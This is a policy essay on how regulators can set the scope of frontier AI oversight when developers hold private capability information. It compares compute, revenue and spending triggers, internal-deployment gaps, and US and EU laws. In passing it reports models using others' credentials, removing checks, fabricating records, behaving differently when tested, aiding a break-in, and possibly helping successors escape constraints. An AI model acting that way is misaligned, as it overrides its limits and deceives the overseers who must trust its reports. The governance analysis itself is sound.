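# Setting the scope of mandated AI oversight when developers know more than regulators

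## What developers know, what regulators can see, and what has to be decided

Mandated AI oversight is the set of legal duties that governments place on companies that build or use artificial intelligence: to register, to report, to test their systems, to let outsiders inspect them and sometimes to wait for permission. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator has to decide which developers and systems to oversee, and how closely. Ideally it would base that decision on what each system can do, and above all on whether it could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. But the developer usually learns this first, and may be the only one who knows. *Private capability information* is what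 a developer knows about its system's abilities that outsiders do not.

Regulators of other dangerous industries have found ways to address the same problem. In the United States, government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with AI, where most duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders.

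### What the developer knows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It treats "information asymmetries" as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk, along with gaps in the science, market failures and slow institutions. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping the model secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data.

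A test result means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. Specialists use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, through better instructions, more attempts or extra software tools. Bengio and colleagues note that the make-up of a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weak points), its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what the team finds. When a developer reports no dangerous capability, it knows whether its people searched for three months or for an afternoon, but someone who reads only the conclusion does not.

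Developers also hold models that nobody outside has used. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen unnamed people, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. This is testimony rather than measurement, but Bengio and colleagues had made the general point in February, and neither company's reply in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* disputes it. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

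*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper describe how internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and broader access. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and the system may read proprietary code, change experimental code or launch training runs. Engineers may also change the system from week to week by training it further on company data or connecting it to other models, so by March it can be rather different from the one tested in January. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment.

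Developers can also know about incidents that outsiders don't. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that stood in their way and fabricating records. The public knows about these incidents because OpenAI chose to publish them. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that a pre-release OpenAI model took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident had a victim outside the company who could report it, but an incident that stays on the developer's own servers does not.

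### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can learn about a released system without its developer's cooperation. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources. None of these is available for a system that never leaves the company. Outsiders also cannot simply build their own copy to study, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost is growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues.

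Regulators can learn less from published safety results than one might expect. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found a safety result for a named model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The firm gave no comparable figures for American companies, some of which publish safety documents with major launches, so the count doesn't show which country's companies are more open.

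California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone's life is in imminent danger. Both laws also require confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks that the developer sees in its internal use of models. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries come without the underlying test data and that neither law gives the state a way to verify them.

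Beyond that, outsiders have to ask developers for information. In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and gave it two weeks to answer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, because they had no better way to find out.

### Three reasons for silence

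A regulator may find no evidence of a dangerous capability because the developer is hiding it, because the developer never looked, or because nobody yet knows how to measure it. From outside, the regulator can't tell which. For example, the companies behind the 813 Chinese releases may have tested some of them privately and others not at all.

Hidden facts are the simplest to deal with, at least in principle, because someone at the company already has the result. Regulators can get it through a legal duty to disclose, with penalties for false or missing statements, or from an employee who has legal protection for speaking up.

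A duty to disclose does not help with facts the developer has not looked for, because the company can truthfully answer that it has no such result. It may also have good commercial reasons not to look. Bengio and colleagues point out that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. A rule that imposes heavier duties only for capabilities the developer knows about makes the problem worse, because the developer can avoid those duties by not testing. The remedy is a duty to test, with some minimum standard of effort.

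Neither duty can help with facts that nobody can measure. Bengio and colleagues write of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes that when models recognise a test, they may make their misbehaviour look rarer or more frequent than it is. In such cases, a regulator can only limit what the system is allowed to access while evidence builds up, and pay for better measurement.

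Bengio and colleagues observe that developers would still know more than policymakers even if researchers closed the gaps in the science. Regulators would also remain ignorant of whatever tests cannot show, even if developers shared every file with them. For this reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities. Many of the precautions it proposed have to start before anyone knows whether the danger is there.

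### The scope of oversight

The regulator has to decide the *scope of oversight*, which has four parts: who is covered, which duties apply, how deep the scrutiny goes and at what stage it starts. The recent American and European texts that Kwon and Casper compare differ on these parts. AIREA in the table is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. The EU Code is the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act.

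| Part of scope | Examples |
|---|---|
| Who | RAISE covers large frontier developers, which must register, and models with some connection to New York. SB 53 has no register. |
| Which duties | SB 53 and RAISE require a published safety framework, incident reports and quarterly summaries on internal use. |
| How deep | SB 53 and RAISE stop at summaries. AIREA would let the government demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). |
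| When | SB 53 and RAISE require a public transparency report before a third party gets access. The EU Code calls for risk assessment across the whole life of a covered model. |

AIREA would give the government the deepest access of the four texts, yet its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a very capable model internally for years without the ban applying. SB 53 and RAISE do cover internal use, and require a review of risk assessments before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Who is covered usually depends on a numerical threshold such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model.

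A mandate can also place duties on the developer, such as reports, audits and tests, or on the use of the system. The simplest duty on use is a rule that a person must approve certain actions, such as a bank transfer or a change to the software that runs a power station, before the system carries them out. An approval rule requires less of the developer's private information about the system's capabilities, because it limits what the system can do however capable it is. But approval is slow, the person may not understand what they are approving, and the regulator still cannot see whether anyone follows the rule inside a developer's offices.

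### Two errors and who pays for them

A regulator with poor information will make two kinds of mistakes. It may put a dangerous system under too little oversight or a harmless one under too much.

Too little oversight largely harms people who had no part in the decision. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using a system to make intimate images of another person without consent, which harms the victim psychologically and socially. Too much oversight first burdens the developer with delay and compliance work. It then affects the developer's customers and anyone else the product would have helped, and it takes up time that the regulator's staff could have spent on a riskier system. Because developers bear much of the burden of too much oversight but only part of the harm from too little, they have a constant incentive to make their systems look less risky to regulators than they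 are.

An invented example shows how the errors trade off; the numbers are purely illustrative. Twenty developers each have one new model. Two of the models have a dangerous capability and eighteen do not. The regulator knows the proportion but cannot tell which two. Say that each dangerous model under light oversight causes 100 units of harm on average, that full oversight prevents this harm entirely, and that full oversight of a harmless model wastes 5 units. Counting only the cost of errors:

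- light oversight for all twenty costs 2 × 100 = 200 units;
- full oversight for all twenty costs 18 × 5 = 90 units.

So the regulator does better with full oversight for everyone, although eighteen of the twenty models do not need it. If *p* is the probability that a given model is dangerous, full oversight has the smaller expected loss whenever 100*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. The answer depends heavily on how much harm a dangerous model does. If it did only 10 units, light oversight for all would lose 20 units, against 90 for full oversight. A regulator who could identify the two dangerous models would give full oversight only to those and avoid all 90 units of loss, which is the value of the missing information in this example.

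Regulators who wait for better evidence are still choosing which error to risk. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench rules that do not work, while delay leaves people exposed. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that a United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

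### Claims, disclosures and findings

Much of the information regulators have comes from developers' own statements, and some of these are better evidence than others. An *unverified claim* is a statement about capability that nobody outside the company has checked, such as that a model poses no serious cyber risk. A *checkable disclosure* is specific enough, and has enough records behind it, for an outsider to test. For example, a developer might report that a particular version of its model, with specified tools and ten attempts at each task, completed four tasks out of a named set of fifty, and that it has kept the logs. This becomes a *verified finding* only after an outsider has compared it with evidence that the developer does not control, for instance by running new tasks on the same version of the model.

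Even fairly candid documents can leave readers relying on the developer for the main conclusion. OpenAI announced that it had "determined" that its GPT-6.2 Astra model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model also met the Critical threshold for biology, but was not confident about this. Even an attentive reader cannot settle the question, because the company made the determination and controls the model.

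In the United States, outside checks on frontier AI developers still depend mostly on the developers' consent. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides for internal and external auditors but is voluntary, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits of all frontier developers, argues that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful.

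### The order of decisions

Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem that any regulator faces. A regulator needs facts such as the capabilities and uses of a company's models to show whether the company falls under the law, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the company does. The solution is to start with a *default scope*, the oversight that applies before the regulator relies on anything the developer says, and to base it on facts that outsiders can observe.

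Developers will then claim that their systems are harmless and ask for lighter treatment, and the regulator has to decide how far an unverified claim may change the default. If it may change the default only a little, the regulator should tell developers what they would have to disclose, and in what form, to change it further. It must also decide what a capability test can establish, since a disclosure is only as reliable as the test behind it. It then has to settle who checks the claims, who pays them and what access they get. The checkers' time is limited, so the regulator must choose what share of claims to check and how heavily to punish a false one. Some systems will still be in doubt after these checks, and for those it must decide whether to allow a limited release first and what evidence would justify widening or withdrawing it.

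## Setting a default from facts outsiders can observe

To set a default scope, the regulator needs a rough idea of how often models of a given kind turn out to be dangerous, and an observable fact, called a *trigger*, that shows which kind a model belongs to. For example, a developer comes under a duty if it uses more than a certain amount of training compute or earns more than a certain sum in a year.

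### What the default is worth

The example of the twenty developers included only the cost of mistakes. A second example, also with invented numbers, includes the cost of oversight and what oversight achieves. Later sections add to this second example.

A developer has a new model, and the regulator estimates from what it can observe that the model is dangerous with probability 0.2. Full oversight costs 10 units, of which the developer bears 8, mostly in staff time and delay, and the public bears 2 for inspectors. It averts an expected 80 units of harm if the model is dangerous. If the model is not dangerous, it still averts 2 units, because inspectors sometimes find security flaws even in harmless products. These costs and benefits are measured relative to light oversight.

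| Policy | Model dangerous (0.2) | Model not dangerous (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light oversight for every model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full oversight for every model | 80 − 10 = 70 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 7.6 |
| Full oversight for dangerous models only | 70 | 0 | 14 |

A regulator who knows only the probability that a model is dangerous does better with full oversight, which is worth 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 8 = 7.6 units per model. A regulator who could see which models are dangerous would spend the 10 units only on those, and gain an average of 14 units per model. Tests, disclosures and audits together can therefore be worth at most the difference, 6.4 units per model. If checking a model costs more than that, the regulator should skip the check and keep the default.

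The default depends on *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous. Full oversight is worth 80*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 10, or 78*p* − 8, which is positive when *p* is above 8/78, about 0.10. It gains 70 units on each dangerous model and loses 8 on each harmless one, so it is still worthwhile when it covers eight harmless models for every dangerous one, but not nine. A trigger should therefore divide models so that more than about one in ten of those above the line are dangerous, and fewer than one in ten of those below it.

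The default also depends on how well oversight works. If inspectors averted 40 units of harm from a dangerous model instead of 80, full oversight would be worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 − 10 = −0.4, and the regulator should start with light oversight. The developer pays 8 of the 10 units that full oversight costs. Even if oversight would avert 80 units of harm, a developer that knows its model is dangerous is better off with light oversight unless it expects to bear at least a tenth of that harm itself.

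### Heavy or light

Nobody knows the real counterparts of these numbers, and much of the political argument is about what they might be.

People who favor heavy oversight as the default usually argue from the size of the possible harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told WPXI that the companies themselves say there is a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence, and he compared this to Russian roulette. If the possible harm is that large, even a small probability is enough to justify heavy oversight. In the example, if full oversight averted 8,000 units of harm instead of 80, a probability of one in a thousand would justify it.

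Another argument for starting with heavy oversight is about timing. The Canary Institute's blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) observes that today's models are fairly easy to catch misbehaving because they hide it poorly. Developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, so what remains tends to be harder to notice. If this is right, a regulator who starts with light oversight and plans to tighten it later may find the evidence it was waiting for harder to get.

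Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes the most developed case for a light default. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he separates the use of AI, which he thinks governments can and already do regulate, from the development of more capable systems, where he doubts they can enforce much. Inspectors can verify nuclear agreements because enrichment plants and reactors are large, and satellites, seismometers and air samples can reveal what happens there. A training run has no such signature, because it uses commercially available chips in a data centre that could equally be forecasting the weather. Anyone can also copy the finished model in seconds.

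Koonin adds two political obstacles. Countries comply with agreements only when compliance demands little of them, so limits on development would bind open democracies more than closed states. Governments will also struggle to maintain any restraint at home, because oncologists, farmers and teachers are among those who would lose by it. He thinks mandatory safety tests before release are unlikely to work because the risks are broad, a model has many uses and development is fast.

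Koonin's doubts imply that oversight averts less harm than the example assumes. If the regulator misses dangerous models, or a foreign rival builds the same thing a few months later, the harm averted might fall from 80 units to 40, and the light default would then be better. But much of his argument is about agreements between states. A domestic regulator can inspect a company's offices and fine it, which no treaty inspector can do to a government. Koonin himself writes that domestic oversight can bring transparency and accountability within a jurisdiction, though it cannot constrain AI development worldwide. That supports modest duties on every large domestic developer more than it supports having no duties.

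Others favour a light default because of the drawbacks of oversight. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would create federal oversight of frontier developers. In a press release from Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for sparing "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem".

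The federal default in the United States is light for now. Koonin describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with government evaluators, and that ruled out interpreting the order as authority for compulsory licensing. The White House has also opposed heavier state rules. In February 2026 it called a Utah bill on frontier developers "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

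A regulator can make heavy oversight the default for some developers and light oversight for others, provided that the trigger sorts them reasonably well.

### Training compute

The most common trigger is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. American laws and bills mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a developer would need about 30,000 of them running for a little over three months to reach the threshold.

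A project of that size is hard to keep entirely secret. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if it does not know what the customer ran on them. A developer with its own data centre has to buy chips and electricity. Outsiders can therefore often work out the most compute a company could have used. The regulator would like to know more than that, but it can learn much less about capability.

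Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on a rented cluster. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training this model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the American threshold. So his point holds for small and medium-sized projects but is weaker for the larger ones that the laws are meant to cover.

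The larger problem is that compute may be a poor indicator of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research identifies 10²⁶ operations as the point where catastrophic risk begins. Supporters of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that made this threshold well known, intended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It also released o1-mini, which was much smaller and almost certainly below the threshold, but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both.

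Models of this kind also do better when they use more computation to work out an answer. This computation happens after training, so a count of training operations leaves it out. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ in what they can do, depending on how much the user spends on each answer.

A compute threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and faster, more developers cross a fixed threshold with models that are far from the frontier. Suppose the threshold in the running example covers ten models, two of them dangerous. Full oversight of the group is worth 2 × 70 − 8 × 8 = 76 units. Two years later, the same threshold covers forty models, three of them dangerous, and full oversight is worth 3 × 70 − 37 × 8 = −86 units. It would now do more harm than good, even though there are more dangerous models. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by covering only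 models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

Developers can game the training-compute total because it isn't settled what counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list choices that a regulator would have to make: whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, whether to count the operations lost when a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, and how to treat a model trained below the threshold using a more efficient design that a model above it discovered. A company close to the threshold will choose whichever answers keep it below, and two states may choose different ones. The regulator would then have to audit training practices just to find out who is covered, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as effort with no gain in safety.

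The FRONTIER Act settles some of these questions. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification. Its definition does not mention artificial data or failed runs.

The bill would also let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold but not lower it. I think most readers of the bill's own criteria would conclude that this is a mistake, because under those criteria the Under Secretary has to consider advances in both hardware and algorithms.

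Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, since more harmless models will cross it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers can then get the same capability from fewer operations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recommends reversing the rule so that the official could lower the threshold. Letting the official move it in either direction would fit the criteria best.

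### Revenue and spending

Revenue is often easier to observe than compute. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and private ones report their revenue to tax authorities and investors. A revenue threshold also spares small firms the cost of compliance, which is the main reason lawmakers like it.

But revenue measures what a company has sold, which may have little to do with what it has built. A retailer isn't dangerous just because it has billions in sales, so laws normally combine revenue with a compute test. The more serious error is to miss a developer that builds powerful models but has little revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes this gap in an earlier draft of the federal bill, which used revenue as its only financial test. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded, at $32 billion. A laboratory like that, with nothing to sell,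 could train frontier models for years without any obligations under the draft.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, has a similar weakness. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training compute cost over $100 million and an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this excludes any system in its first year on sale, when people know least about it.

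Companies can also arrange their accounts to suit a revenue test. They can hold back a product until the new year, or put research in one subsidiary and sales in another. Most of the laws therefore add up the revenue of affiliated companies.

Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a developer may be building, since frontier research is expensive whether or not anyone buys the result. The FRONTIER Act counts what a company and its affiliates have spent on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation over the previous 36 months. It counts this spending regardless of accounting treatment, so a company cannot lower the total by recording some of it as an investment instead of a cost. However, a private company's spending is harder for outsiders to see than its revenue, and a spending test would miss a cheap breakthrough by a small team.

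The bill closes only part of the gap that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes. Its heavier tiers apply only to laboratories with both high spending and a minimum revenue, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the faults of compute with a broader proposal, *entity-based regulation*, in which the law covers large AI developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. For example, the law could cover any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or on compute. They expect this to mean five to ten firms in the United States. They point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change too quickly for separate rules on each product to stay current.

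The proposal addresses what the rules cover as well as what triggers them. Some dangers at a frontier developer are not tied to any one model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a rival might steal a valuable training method. Rules about the company's security and procedures can address both risks, which rules about models would miss. They can also take effect during training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear and when nobody can yet measure them well.

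Examining a company once could also cost much less than examining each of its models, if most of the work consists of examining the same security team and procedures. In the running example, model-by-model oversight costs 10 units per model, or 50 for a developer with five. If company-wide oversight cost less, the regulator could afford to cover more harmless models for each dangerous one.

However, a company-wide trigger doesn't identify which of a company's systems deserve attention. A large developer may have dozens of models, and an inspector who treats them all alike will waste time on most of them. The trigger could also miss a small firm that reaches a dangerous capability by building on a published model or finding a much cheaper method. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should replace every other kind of rule. The o1-mini example supports their argument about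 compute, but it is weaker support for their argument about company size, because its developer was one of the largest in the field. Nobody has yet shown how a spending test would handle an equally capable model from a company that spends too little to trigger it.

Company size is probably the better trigger for duties about security, staff and procedures, but duties about a particular release still need a trigger based on some fact about the model.

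### Capability thresholds and official designation

A law could base its scope directly on dangerous capabilities rather than on proxies, for example by covering any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If the regulator could observe such capabilities, it would hardly need the other triggers.

Capability thresholds usually can't determine where oversight begins, though they are more useful for adjusting it afterward. Only a test can show whether a model has crossed one, and a developer that runs its own tests can keep its model below the threshold by not testing hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so a law that waited for proof would take effect too late to gather the evidence it needs. A capability threshold will therefore miss dangerous models that nobody has tested hard enough.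 It may also cover harmless ones that do well on a test but could not do the same damage in practice.

*Designation* is a decision by officials that a particular model or company is covered by the law. Officials can weigh several kinds of evidence together, including how many people use the model, and can catch a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold. They err mainly by overlooking things, and they are unlikely to notice a model that its developer uses only in-house. Designation is also slow, because the company will want to contest it, and it invites lobbying. A developer can delay a decision by giving officials too little information or too much.

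### The rules in force and under debate

The main American and European texts combine these triggers in different ways. The table shows their coverage as it stood in December 2026.

| Text | Status | Basic coverage | Heavier tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | In force since August 2025 | General-purpose AI models | Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
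| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ operations with some connection to New York | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the House | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | *Large*: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. *Very large*: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

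The European rules are the only ones here that use all the steps from presumption to designation. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as those models improve. Since officials can't easily observe capabilities, the Act presumes, until someone shows otherwise, that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of the American threshold) has high-impact capabilities.

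Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive before the model is finished. The developer, which knows more about the model than the Commission does, bears the burden of proof if it wants an exception. It may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk despite meeting the condition, and the Commission may accept or reject them.

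The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, results on benchmarks (standard tests) and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes.

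California cannot designate a model as covered by SB 53. If a developer trained a plainly dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the law would not apply to it until the legislature changed the law. The state's technology department will, however, recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027. The New York legislature first passed RAISE with a test based on spending $100 million on training compute, but later amendments replaced it with California's revenue test.

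The FRONTIER Act would sort developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. *Large* developers would also register, publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. A licensed outside body would continually assess *very large* developers, of which there are roughly five according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Revenue and spending figures would be checked on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could not stay in a lower tier until its financial year ends.

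These thresholds differ from the states'. A company with a frontier model, $600 million in yearly revenue and $300 million of AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the California and New York laws but would fall in the lowest tier of the federal bill. One with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not under either state law. The difference matters because the bill as introduced would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53 and RAISE among the laws the bill is meant to address.

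It is doubtful that the bill will pass in this form. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the text had still not appeared and that the new version would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. None of these accounts mentions new coverage thresholds. If the bill does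 not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### The circle around internal deployment

All these triggers work best when a developer releases something. They are much harder to apply to internal deployment, because the regulator needs legal authority to obtain the facts that would give it that authority, a circular problem that Kwon and Casper identify.

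Suppose a company rents enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The finished model could be the most capable in the world, but the company sells nothing and uses the model only to speed up its own research.

In Europe, whether the AI Act covers the model depends on how the company uses it. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. To tell whether this company is still doing research or has begun to rely on the model in its operations, an official would need records of who uses it and for what, which only the company has.

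In California, the company is over the compute threshold, but it has no revenue, so it is not a large developer, and only large developers must report on internal risks. It also has no release to publish a report about. Almost its only remaining duty is to report serious incidents, and the state keeps no register from which officials could learn that the company exists. New York will keep a register, but only of large developers, so this company would not be on it. Kwon and Casper point out that even for large developers, the register will list the developer but not its internal systems.

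AIREA, the Senate bill that would let the government demand code, data and model weights, is the clearest example of the circular problem. Officials would have to know which company to ask, but they would have no reason to ask anyone about a system used only internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, has a related gap. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

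One option for regulators is to use facts that other companies hold. A cloud provider's invoices and a chip maker's sales records can show, without the developer's cooperation, that somebody has the means to train a frontier model. These records show a project's scale rather than its purpose, but scale is enough to justify a few questions.

Another option is to require developers to register. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration, whether or not it planned to release the model. The regulator would then have to prove only that an unregistered company had crossed the thresholds, and could consider the danger later. The bill's outside assessments of very large developers would also cover internal use. Lori Trahan's office describes emergency powers that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal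 use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The lightest duties should apply to the most developers, because they cost so little. Suppose that in the running example a registration costs 0.1 units and lets the regulator apply the full-oversight default, worth 7.6 units, to a developer it would otherwise have overlooked. Registration then breaks even if it reveals one such developer in every 76 that register. By this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act starts its register one tier too high, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also recommends extending it to every frontier developer.

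A register still depends on companies being willing to sign it, or afraid not to. The same post objects that the bill gives the new Under Secretary no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. An official who suspected that an unregistered laboratory had crossed the threshold could ask, but the laboratory could decline to answer.

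## Deciding how much weight an unverified claim can carry

Developers under full oversight by default will often say that their model is not dangerous and that their duties should be lighter. Many will be right. In the running example, four out of five models are harmless. But the regulator cannot tell which ones, so it has to decide whether an unverified claim should change a developer's duties.

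### Why a free denial tells the regulator nothing

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. Suppose the regulator believes every developer that says "not dangerous" and gives it light oversight. Every developer will say it, whether its model is harmless or dangerous, because doing so saves the 8 units that full oversight would cost the company. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the statement, and the probability that any one developer has a dangerous model stays at 0.2. Every model gets light oversight, and the value of the policy falls from 7.6 units per model to 0.

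The regulator could tolerate some dishonesty. If a fraction *q* of the developers with dangerous models deny the danger and the rest admit it, believing developers is worth 0.2 × (1 − *q*) × 70, or 14(1 − *q*), units per model. This value falls from 14 if they are all honest to 0 if they all lie. It beats the default of 7.6 only when *q* is below about 0.46, so more than half of these developers would have to admit the danger and accept duties they could avoid by denying it.

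In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard analysis of cheap talk, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much a speaker can convey depends on how closely its interests match the listener's. Suppose danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants scrutiny to match the danger, and the developer always wants it 0.1 lower. The regulator can't rely on an exact figure, because the developer would understate it, but it can rely on a statement that the danger is above or below 0.7. It then sets scrutiny at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". A developer whose danger is 0.75 wants scrutiny of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully says "above". If the developer wanted scrutiny at least 0.25 lower, no statement would convey anything.

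The developer in the running example wants light oversight whether or not its model is dangerous, so the regulator learns nothing from its denial. If the developer expected to pay for more than a tenth of the harm, it would want full oversight for a dangerous model, but still light oversight for a harmless one, where there is little harm to avert. The regulator wants the same, so it could believe the developer. Legal liability can create this incentive for ordinary damage. It works less well for the catastrophes that frontier laws address, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and its managers may doubt that a court would trace the harm to their model.

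### How the motive changes with the duty

Developers have reason to understate a dangerous capability when it brings heavier duties, but other duties give them reason to overstate how reliable their systems are. For example, if the law requires a person to approve each bank transfer that a system makes, the developer would like an exemption, and it gets one by persuading the regulator that the system hardly ever makes mistakes.

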